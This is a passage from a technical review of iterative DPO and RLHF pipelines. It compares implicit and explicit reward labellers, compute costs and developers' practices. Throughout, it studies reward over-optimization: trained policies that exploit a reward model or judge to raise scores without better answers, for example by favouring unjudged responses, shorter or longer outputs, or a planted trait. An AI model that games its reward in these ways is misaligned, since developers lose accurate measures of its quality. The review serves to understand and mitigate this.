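where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $D$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimization. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence. In the example, one round of picking the best of eight uses about 1.2 units, and three rounds use about 5.2.

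The bound holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so it applies to both explicit and implicit rewards. Labels that either reward computes from those comparisons do not increase $M$. An explicit model trained on a larger outside dataset starts with a higher ceiling, but the logarithm limits the benefit. If one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 60,000 to 600,000 raises the ceiling by about 22%.

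Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The theory assumes that the pairs were chosen without knowledge of their rewards, so it does not directly cover a loop that uses earlier labels to decide what to compare next.

### Over-optimization without an explicit reward model

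In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model. They used DPO and two related methods, Identity Preference Optimization and SLiC, to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on forum summaries. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

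With all three methods, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell. Under a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models typically performed best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimize almost immediately. Identity Preference Optimization was less prone to over-optimization than the other methods. The curve from earlier work on explicit reward models fitted these results well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the policies were exploiting more than length.

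The cause differs from that in RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on differences between paired responses, so it leaves the probability of other responses largely undetermined. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which the first two are compared twice and given opposite preference labels. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, which no one has judged.

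An explicit reward model can also give an unjustified score to an unseen response, but the policy changes only if the loop samples and labels that response. Under DPO, the policy may start producing the response without that step. Iterative sampling would then bring it into the next round's pairs, where a good labeller could reject it, but a labeller that uses the implicit reward might prefer it. Suppose the reference model gives each of three responses a probability of one third, and DPO moves the policy to 5%, 5% and 90%. The third response, which was never judged, then has the highest log-ratio and so receives the highest implicit reward.

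These experiments show that over-optimization persists without an explicit reward model, but they used fixed data and a single pass, so they do not measure how fast a self-labelling loop deteriorates. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes performance that rises and then falls as common among direct alignment methods. DICE's gains shrank in its third round, though the DICE paper attributes this to repeated prompts.

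### Fresh labels and a fresh start

New trusted labels address the problem most directly because they cover the responses the policy has begun to produce. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of collecting labels, retraining the reward model and training the policy with PPO. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

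The first-round policy's gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. When the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round, the fourth-round policies kept positive gold scores even at that distance. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

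Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to carry information forward:

- Training each reward model on the pooled labels from every round worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less.
- Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round never recovered after over-optimizing in the second.
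- Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but could not rescue runs that had already over-optimized badly.

The second result agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that restarting mostly stops a planted trait from growing. But PPO with a very weak KL penalty moves a policy much further than a few rounds of DPO usually do, so continuing from the previous policy may be less harmful in a DPO loop. Restarting is also worthwhile only if the fresh labels add information, and labels from an unchanged labeller would add little.

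A pipeline with an implicit reward model can use both remedies. DPO can train on new human-labelled pairs, although the DPO labeller in D2PO hardly changed after training on 50 of them. Restarting the policy is more complicated when it is also the labeller, because the reset would erase what the labeller had learned, so the developer would have to keep the earlier policy as a separate labeller.

Fresh feedback can come from users instead of paid annotators. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a system for placing advertisements in language model responses, alternates between updating its reward model on user feedback and training the policy with DPO on the new scores.

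### Updating the reward model without new labels

Developers who cannot afford new labels can reweight the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a reward model too simple to represent human preferences has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. Even with unlimited preference pairs from the starting policy, training finds the best trade-off for that policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for the current policy's.

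Their method retrains the reward model at intervals and multiplies each old pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the pairs and $\pi_t$ is the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each response, the pair counts nine times as much. In PPO training on summarization and chat tasks, the corrected reward model produced better policies than ordinary RLHF, DPO and other baselines.

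Reweighting can only emphasize mistakes that are already evident in the old pairs, so it can't help detect the trick from the worked example if no pair contains it. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove also grows with the largest weight. When a policy is far from its starting point, some weights can become so large that a few pairs dominate training. An implicit pipeline could apply similar weights to the DPO loss, since it already has the policies' probabilities.

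*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead creates new pairs for the reward model. After each DPO round, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the method treats the new policy's response as the better one. It discards a pair if the current reward model scores the old response much higher. The reward model then trains on the remaining pairs and some of its own earlier labels. The table compares results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

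| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Iterative DPO, frozen reward model, 3 rounds | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, 2 policy updates | 54.1 | 38.4 |

Part of the lead may come from checkpoint selection, since Mutual-Taught saves the policy every 50 steps and keeps the version that most often beats the previous one. But the updated reward model also helped a different policy. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 46.8% after a single round of DPO on data labelled by the updated reward model, compared with 42.0% when the original labelled the data. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, entirely because of better reasoning scores.

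The method assumes that the newer policy is better, which is false under over-optimization. If the policy learned a way to raise its reward without improving its responses in the last round, most of the new pairs would train the reward model to score that behaviour highly. The explicit model would then act more like DICE's implicit reward, which also favours whatever the latest round made more common. The filter and the checkpoint selection use the current reward model, so neither would catch an error that this model also makes. Shi, Huang and colleagues warn that unlimited iterations may still lead to over-optimization.

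Another approach adapts the reward model to new responses without assuming which ones are better. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does this continually during PPO training and reports faster improvement than with a frozen reward model.

### Ensembles and merged policies

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Using the lowest score would prevent the trick in the worked example from working if at least one model scored it low, but not if all of them overrated it. Wolf and colleagues built their ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging either the scores or the weights gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, ensembles came close to the results from pooling all the labels.

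An implicit pipeline could build an ensemble from several DPO-trained models. Successive versions of one policy would be a poor choice because they tend to share errors. Independently trained models would be better, but the pipeline would then have to maintain separate labelling models, which it was designed to avoid.

Merging applies a similar idea to the policy. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) averages the parameters of policies from earlier rounds and uses the result as the next reference model. It learns each policy's weight by testing how well the merged model separates chosen from rejected responses. An extra term discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

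The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on conversations from HH-RLHF. An explicit reward model, UltraRM-13B, labelled the new responses, and the researchers flipped a share of the labels at random. The table gives the percentage win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. GPT-4.1-nano judged the comparisons.

| Reference model and round | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
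| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either method, round 1 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| Previous policy, round 2 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| Previous policy, round 3 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 49.0 |
| Merged policies, round 2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 51.3 |
| Merged policies, round 3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 |

The ordinary loop with a frozen explicit labeller improved through all three rounds when no labels were flipped, but peaked in the second when 10% were flipped. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to over-optimization and accumulated noise, but their figures suggest that noise was the main cause. The average score from UltraRM-13B fell from 0.621 in the second round to 0.589 in the third. If the policy had learned to exploit that model, the score should have kept rising while quality fell.

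When half the labels were flipped, they carried no information, and the policy stayed near 50%. But the earlier Pythia loop, whose reward model was also trained on flipped labels, fell far below that. Merging seems to help with scattered errors, but this experiment does not show whether it would stop a policy from exploiting a consistent error.

Merging past policies doesn't require an explicit reward model, so a pipeline that relies on an implicit reward can use it. The preference pairs used to set the merging weights should preferably be labelled by people, because self-labelled pairs would give more weight to whichever past policy shared the labeller's errors.

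### How sampling and the reference model affect the loop

Some failures occur even when every label is correct. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated rounds with known preference probabilities. They mainly study Identity Preference Optimization, whose optimum has a simple formula, and reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. In the notation used for DPO, each round gives

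$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{y'}\mu_t(y')\,P(y\succ y')\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

Here $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\pi_0$ is a fixed source of responses. The reference model resets to the latest policy every round when $\alpha = 1$ and never changes when $\alpha = 0$. All responses come from the current policy when $\lambda = 1$.

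Resetting the reference every round eventually puts all the probability on the top response if people's preferences rank the responses consistently and are stronger between responses further apart in the ranking. The ideal loop concentrates in the same way. Keeping some weight on a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the final policy can still be very concentrated if $\beta$ is small.

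Preferences can also form a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + m$. Starting near an even split among the three, the policy keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 70% preferences, $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reference and only on-policy responses, the left side is 1.33, so the policy oscillates. If half the responses come from a fixed source, the left side drops to 0.33 and the policy can settle. If the reference resets every round, mixing in responses from a fixed source isn't enough for the policy to settle as long as any responses still come from the policy.

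This kind of oscillation matters less in a loop with a frozen reward model, explicit or implicit, because the model gives each response a single score and so its labels cannot contain a cycle. Cycles can enter through fresh human labels or a judge that compares responses in pairs. With a frozen reward model, the policy is more likely to concentrate on one response, and a more accurate reward model would not prevent this.

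Chen, He and colleagues simulated the process on 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ordered sets of preferences, each built from human ratings of four responses. Oscillation and concentration both increased when the reference followed the policy more closely or the updates became stronger. The simulations updated probabilities directly and trained no language models. Both remedies, a more stable reference and a share of responses from a fixed source, can be used with any labeller. DICE uses a form of the second when it replays old pairs.

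### Checking the policy with a second judge

If one model both labels the responses and measures progress, over-optimization looks like success. Lee and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They ran online DPO, which collects new pairs throughout training, on models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and deliberately weak reward model; the explicit reward models Skywork and Beaver; and members of the GPT-5 family. Each judge labelled the training pairs and also compared the trained policy with its starting model. As an outside check, they measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

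On harmlessness data, policies trained with DeBERTa often won more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa, while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%. The trade-off was generally milder with the stronger judges, Skywork and Beaver, but Gemma-2B still lost an average of 9.6 points with Beaver, compared with 12.4 with DeBERTa. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1 because some training runs collapsed and others did not. One successful run may therefore be weak evidence that the next will succeed.

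Oh and colleagues also tested whether choosing informative pairs for the judge would help. Their method selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. It rarely beat random selection and made each cycle about 20 times slower, although it prevented the collapses in Gemma-2B. Developers who buy a limited number of fresh labels may do about as well by labelling random pairs.

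Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning can miss some declines in the quality of open-ended answers. A second reward model that is not used in training can score those answers directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the training reward model's score and that of a held-out reference reward model as a measure of over-optimization. Developers can stop the loop when the training model's score keeps rising but the held-out model's score does not. The check works best if the two models were trained on different preference data, since models with the same biases would misjudge the same answers.

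Simple statistics can also help detect problems. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth cycle, while the language model judge recorded only a limited drop in coherence.

A pipeline that labels only with DPO's implicit reward has no held-out reward model, and the implicit reward is a poor substitute for one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relation between this reward's accuracy and the quality of the policy, which is consistent with the HH-RLHF runs of He and colleagues. The developer therefore still needs human judgments, a prompted judge or an explicit reward model to decide when to stop.

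## Costs, cheaper substitutes and what developers do

With an implicit reward, developers don't have to train a separate reward model. But each round of iterative DPO still requires generating new responses, scoring each one and running DPO again, and in measured runs these steps took more compute than the reward model did. Some researchers save more compute by training an explicit reward model once and transferring what it has learned to a single DPO run, instead of repeating rounds. Many developers replace both implicit rewards and explicit reward models with an automatic answer check or a prompted judge.

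### What one round costs

The computation in a round can be measured in units of one forward pass of the policy over one response. By a standard estimate, training on a response takes about three units, because computing the gradient takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. In this example, the loop samples eight responses per prompt, the explicit reward model is as large as the policy, and the reference model resets to the latest policy every round.

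| Step, for one prompt | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate eight responses | 8 | 8 |
| Score them | 8 | 16 |
| Compute the reference probabilities for the chosen pair | 2 | 0 |
| Train the policy on the pair | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 30 |

The implicit reward needs two passes per response, one through the latest policy and one through the policy before it. The pass through the latest policy also supplies the reference probabilities for training. If the developer saves the policy's probabilities during generation, both totals fall to 22. These counts understate generation time, because the policy produces tokens one at a time, whereas a scoring pass handles a whole response at once.

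The implicit design doesn't clearly save storage either. The explicit loop keeps a reward model and the implicit loop keeps an older policy, but neither has to be in memory while the policy trains. Lambert notes that precomputing the reference model's log-probabilities halves DPO's peak memory, and this saving is available with any labeller.

An explicit reward model can also be much smaller than the policy, whereas computing an implicit reward requires running the policy itself. Dong and colleagues cite a Mistral policy that reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after training with labels from PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, using a model of that size to compare every pair among eight responses would take about 3 units, much less than implicit scoring.

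With the explicit design, developers also have to train a reward model, unless they download a public one. But the implicit design needs a DPO-trained policy before it can label anything. This requires no extra training if the pipeline would have started with DPO anyway. Dong and colleagues start their loop from a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, so switching to implicit labels would add a DPO run.

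Zhang and colleagues timed four methods in their controlled experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used four A6000 graphics processors and about 4,700 training prompts.

| Method | Hours | Average win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.92 | 63.26 |
| Reward distillation | 1.54 | 64.59 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 67.95 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 | 72.69 |

DP3O, a distillation method described below, runs DPO but also trains a reward model and scores the original pairs with it. These two extra steps therefore took about 0.63 hours. If the loop spent the same time on its reward model and 0.92 hours on training the policy, generating and scoring new responses took the remaining 1.12 hours, or 42% of the total.

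By this estimate, dropping the reward model would save at most 24% of the loop's time. If the developer first had to run DPO to obtain an implicit reward, the loop would take about 0.3 hours longer than with the explicit model. Because the experiment was so small, fixed overhead such as loading models may distort the proportions.

Generation can take an even larger share on reasoning tasks. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with four A800 processors. Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training. A developer with a similar pipeline would save more time by sampling fewer or shorter responses than by changing the labeller.

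Keeping an explicit reward model up to date adds to its cost. In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues retrained a reward model every round on about 7,500 responses that a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had graded. The policy's average score rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. They didn't test a frozen reward model for comparison, so the updates may not have caused the gain.

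### Distilling a reward model into one DPO run

Distillation keeps the explicit reward model but removes the loop, so the policy doesn't generate any responses during training. The developer trains the reward model on the original preference pairs, uses it to score the same pairs, and trains the policy to match the scores.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues proposed one version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). It trains the policy so that the gap in its implicit reward matches the gap in the explicit reward:

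$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

Unlike the DPO loss with hard labels, this loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap between the two responses, so training does not keep widening the gap.

Zhang and colleagues match probabilities instead, in a method they call Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization, or DP3O. Let $\hat p$ be the explicit model's probability that the chosen response is better, and let $p_\theta = \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l))$ be the policy's. The loss is

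$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p\big)\log p_\theta + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\log(1-p_\theta)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the original label counts in the loss. At $\alpha = 1$ the loss is ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha = 0$ the policy learns only from the explicit reward model.

Suppose the explicit model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better and $\alpha = 0.5$. The target probability is then 85%, which the policy reaches when its implicit reward is about 1.7 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. If the explicit model gives the chosen response only a 20% chance, contradicting the label, the target drops to 60%. With a doubtful label, the policy therefore still learns to favour the chosen response, but less strongly.

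The two versions treat large reward gaps differently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5 means a 99.3% preference and a gap of 8 means 99.97%. The squared loss heavily penalizes a policy for learning a gap of 5 instead of 8, while DP3O treats the two gaps almost the same. This may be one reason DP3O did better in the controlled test.

Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical argument for using probabilities instead of hard labels. If people prefer one response 70% of the time, a single recorded choice will favor the other response 30% of the time. They prove that a loss computed with the true probabilities varies no more from dataset to dataset than one computed with hard labels. A trained reward model only estimates these probabilities, so their bound on the policy's error includes an extra term that grows with the reward model's error and with $1-\alpha$. Distillation helps when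 the reward model's errors do less harm than the label noise it removes.

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, DP3O achieved half of iterative DPO's improvement over ordinary DPO and took 36% of the extra time. That is a clear gap in results, although they describe the two methods' results as comparable.

The average also combines a small gap with a larger one. Against the starting model's responses, DP3O nearly matched the loop, winning 82.7% of comparisons to the loop's 84.3%. Against the dataset's preferred responses, it won 53.2% to the loop's 61.1%. With about 2,500 test prompts, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. However, DP3O overtook the loop when Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, because its softer targets reflect the reward model's uncertainty.

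They also tested larger models trained on UltraFeedback. DP3O's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% with Mistral-7B and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for ordinary DPO. The figures for the older methods came from another paper, so differences in setup may have contributed to the gaps. With Mistral-7B, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the time.

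Distillation might also improve an implicit labeller. Zhang and colleagues found that a DP3O policy's implicit reward predicted preferences more accurately than an ordinary DPO policy's. A developer could train an explicit model once, distil it into the policy, and then run a self-labelling loop without the explicit model. Zhang's team did not test such a loop, so it is unclear whether the added accuracy would last as the policy changed.

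### Tasks with checkable answers

On mathematics problems with known answers, iterative DPO needs neither kind of reward. The developer samples several solutions, compares each final answer with the correct one, and pairs a right solution with a wrong one.

Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of this procedure on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8,000 problems. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. SimpleRL-Zero, which used reinforcement learning on the same starting model and the same number of problems, reached 48.8%. Solving one more problem on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition that counts for a fifth of the average, would raise the average by more than this 0.6-point difference.

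How much compute DPO saves depends on which reinforcement learning run it is compared with. SimpleRL-Zero used 32 H100 processors for a day and a half, or 48 processor-days, while the DPO run used four A800s for less than a day. PURE-VR, another reinforcement learning run, scored 47.7% using eight A100s for one day, which is much closer to the DPO run's compute.

Tu and colleagues also compared answer checks with explicit reward models in a single round of DPO. They trained one reward model to score whole solutions and another to score individual steps. A fourth method combined the step scores with answer checks, so that a convincing but wrong solution would become a rejected response. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four mathematics test sets.

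| Starting model | Before DPO | Answer check | Whole-solution reward | Step reward | Step reward and answer check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 |

No reward model beat the plain answer check by more than one point. The starting model mattered far more, since DPO improved both Qwen models but barely changed Llama.

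An answer check can't rank two correct solutions, and it produces no pair when every sampled solution is right or every one is wrong. With eight samples, a problem that the policy solves half the time yields a usable pair 99% of the time. That falls to 34% for a problem it solves 95% of the time, and to 15% for one it solves 2% of the time. The loop gets fewer pairs from a fixed set of problems as the policy masters them.

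Tu and colleagues' policy nearly stopped improving after three rounds. They then raised the sampling temperature to get more varied solutions, and the policy improved further. They still expect DPO to explore too little for long training runs, and suggest that reinforcement learning may be needed to go further.

### Who labels the pairs in practice

In 2024, open-source developers had good reason to train a reward model for labelling. Dong and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RewardBench both as a prompted judge and after training it as the explicit reward model for their iterative DPO loop. Training raised its accuracy from 44.3% to 65.1% on hard chat and from 73.5% to 86.4% on reasoning.

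Meta could afford human labels for Llama 3, released the same year. People compared responses from several versions of the model, and the DPO stage trained the model on their choices. Meta did this for six rounds, with new comparisons each time. It also trained an explicit reward model, but used it to select responses for supervised fine-tuning rather than to label DPO pairs.

The Allen Institute for AI used a prompted judge for Tülu 3, also in 2024. GPT-4o rated responses from many models, including Tülu's own fine-tuned version, and the ratings determined the DPO pairs. The next stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, used a trained reward model only as the starting point for the value network, which estimates how much reward a partial response will eventually earn.

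The institute's later *Olmo 3* (2025) also places preference tuning before reinforcement learning, but builds pairs with a method called Delta Learning. For the reasoning version, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. The method assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so the responses don't need to be scored individually. This takes little compute, but the pairs don't come from the policy being trained, so they can't show its mistakes.

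Mistral still trains a separate reward model to label preference pairs. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters trained with online DPO. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, and the reward model predicts which one people would prefer.

The loss uses the predicted probability instead of a hard label, much as DP3O does at $\alpha = 0$. Mistral also adjusts the reward model's confidence to make these probabilities more accurate. If a response gets stuck in an endless loop, a simple rule overrides the reward model and labels that response the loser.

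According to *Ministral 3*, online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO. For its reasoning models, Mistral applies online DPO after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning first uses problems with known answers, then a prompted judge that checks open-ended responses against a list of criteria.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses online DPO without a trained reward model. A prompted 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rates the helpfulness of 12 responses per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter policy and eight for the 70-billion-parameter policy. The highest- and lowest-rated responses form the preference pair. An earlier reinforcement learning stage rewards the models only for outputs that a program can check.

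Both online runs finished in under 12 hours. The smaller policy used 16 computing nodes for training and eight for the judge, a third of the total. The larger policy used 128 and 16, so the judge's share fell to a ninth. A fixed judge takes a smaller share of the compute as the policy grows, whereas the compute needed to score with the policy's implicit reward grows with the policy.

The larger Apertus model first went through offline DPO, with a more elaborate labelling process. Twenty-four models answered each prompt, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model rated every response separately for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Producing 246,000 pairs took about 25 million ratings. The Qwen model was also one of the 24, and its responses made up 21.6% of the chosen ones. The Apertus team acknowledges that the Qwen model may have rated its own responses too highly.

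The Apertus team also tried using the policy as its own critic in a later stage, where the model learns to follow a charter of principles from written feedback instead of preference pairs. Self-criticism produced a 73.2% win rate on following the charter, compared with 67.4% for feedback from the Qwen judge. But it lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose the Qwen judge. Although this tested written criticism rather than an implicit reward, it shows that a policy's own feedback can improve the target behaviour and still be the worse choice overall.

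Some developers still use DPO without a loop. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs for two Japanese models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. None of the recipes above uses DPO's implicit reward to label new responses.

### Why adoption is weak evidence

The popularity of a labelling method doesn't show that it is reliable. In late 2023, Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* attributed DPO's early success largely to chance, the UltraFeedback dataset and ease of implementation. Lambert later wrote in a textbook that developers kept using DPO for its simplicity even though reinforcement learning performed slightly better in several comparisons. Developers may likewise choose a prompted judge because they can start using it without collecting preference data or training anything, even if a trained reward model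 would rank responses more accurately.

The post also reported, based on private conversations, that leading laboratories trained their reward models separately from their policies. That practice predates most work on iterative DPO and applied to reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every new response. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a DPO loop benefits from the same separation.

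Developers also change several parts of a recipe at once. Mistral's comparison of online and offline DPO involved new responses, soft labels and rules for endless loops, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward model. The Apertus team compared offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two, always with a prompted judge. Neither comparison included an implicit reward.

A training recipe that works for one model may fail for another. When the Apertus team applied its best online settings for the 8-billion-parameter model to an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, average response length fell from 280 to 160 tokens and the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model prevented the damage. Mistral's online DPO substantially improved its two larger reasoning models on public chat benchmarks, but not its 3-billion-parameter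 model. Mistral released that model because people preferred it in internal tests.

The Apertus team chose its online learning rate using experiments in which a software error made the initial policy generate the responses instead of the current one. The team fixed the error but kept the learning rate.

Finally, these recipes are not a demanding test of their labellers. Each Apertus online run passed over its prompts only once, and developers release the checkpoints that perform well. Their reports therefore provide little evidence of how long a labeller stays accurate if training continues, or how often similar runs fail.
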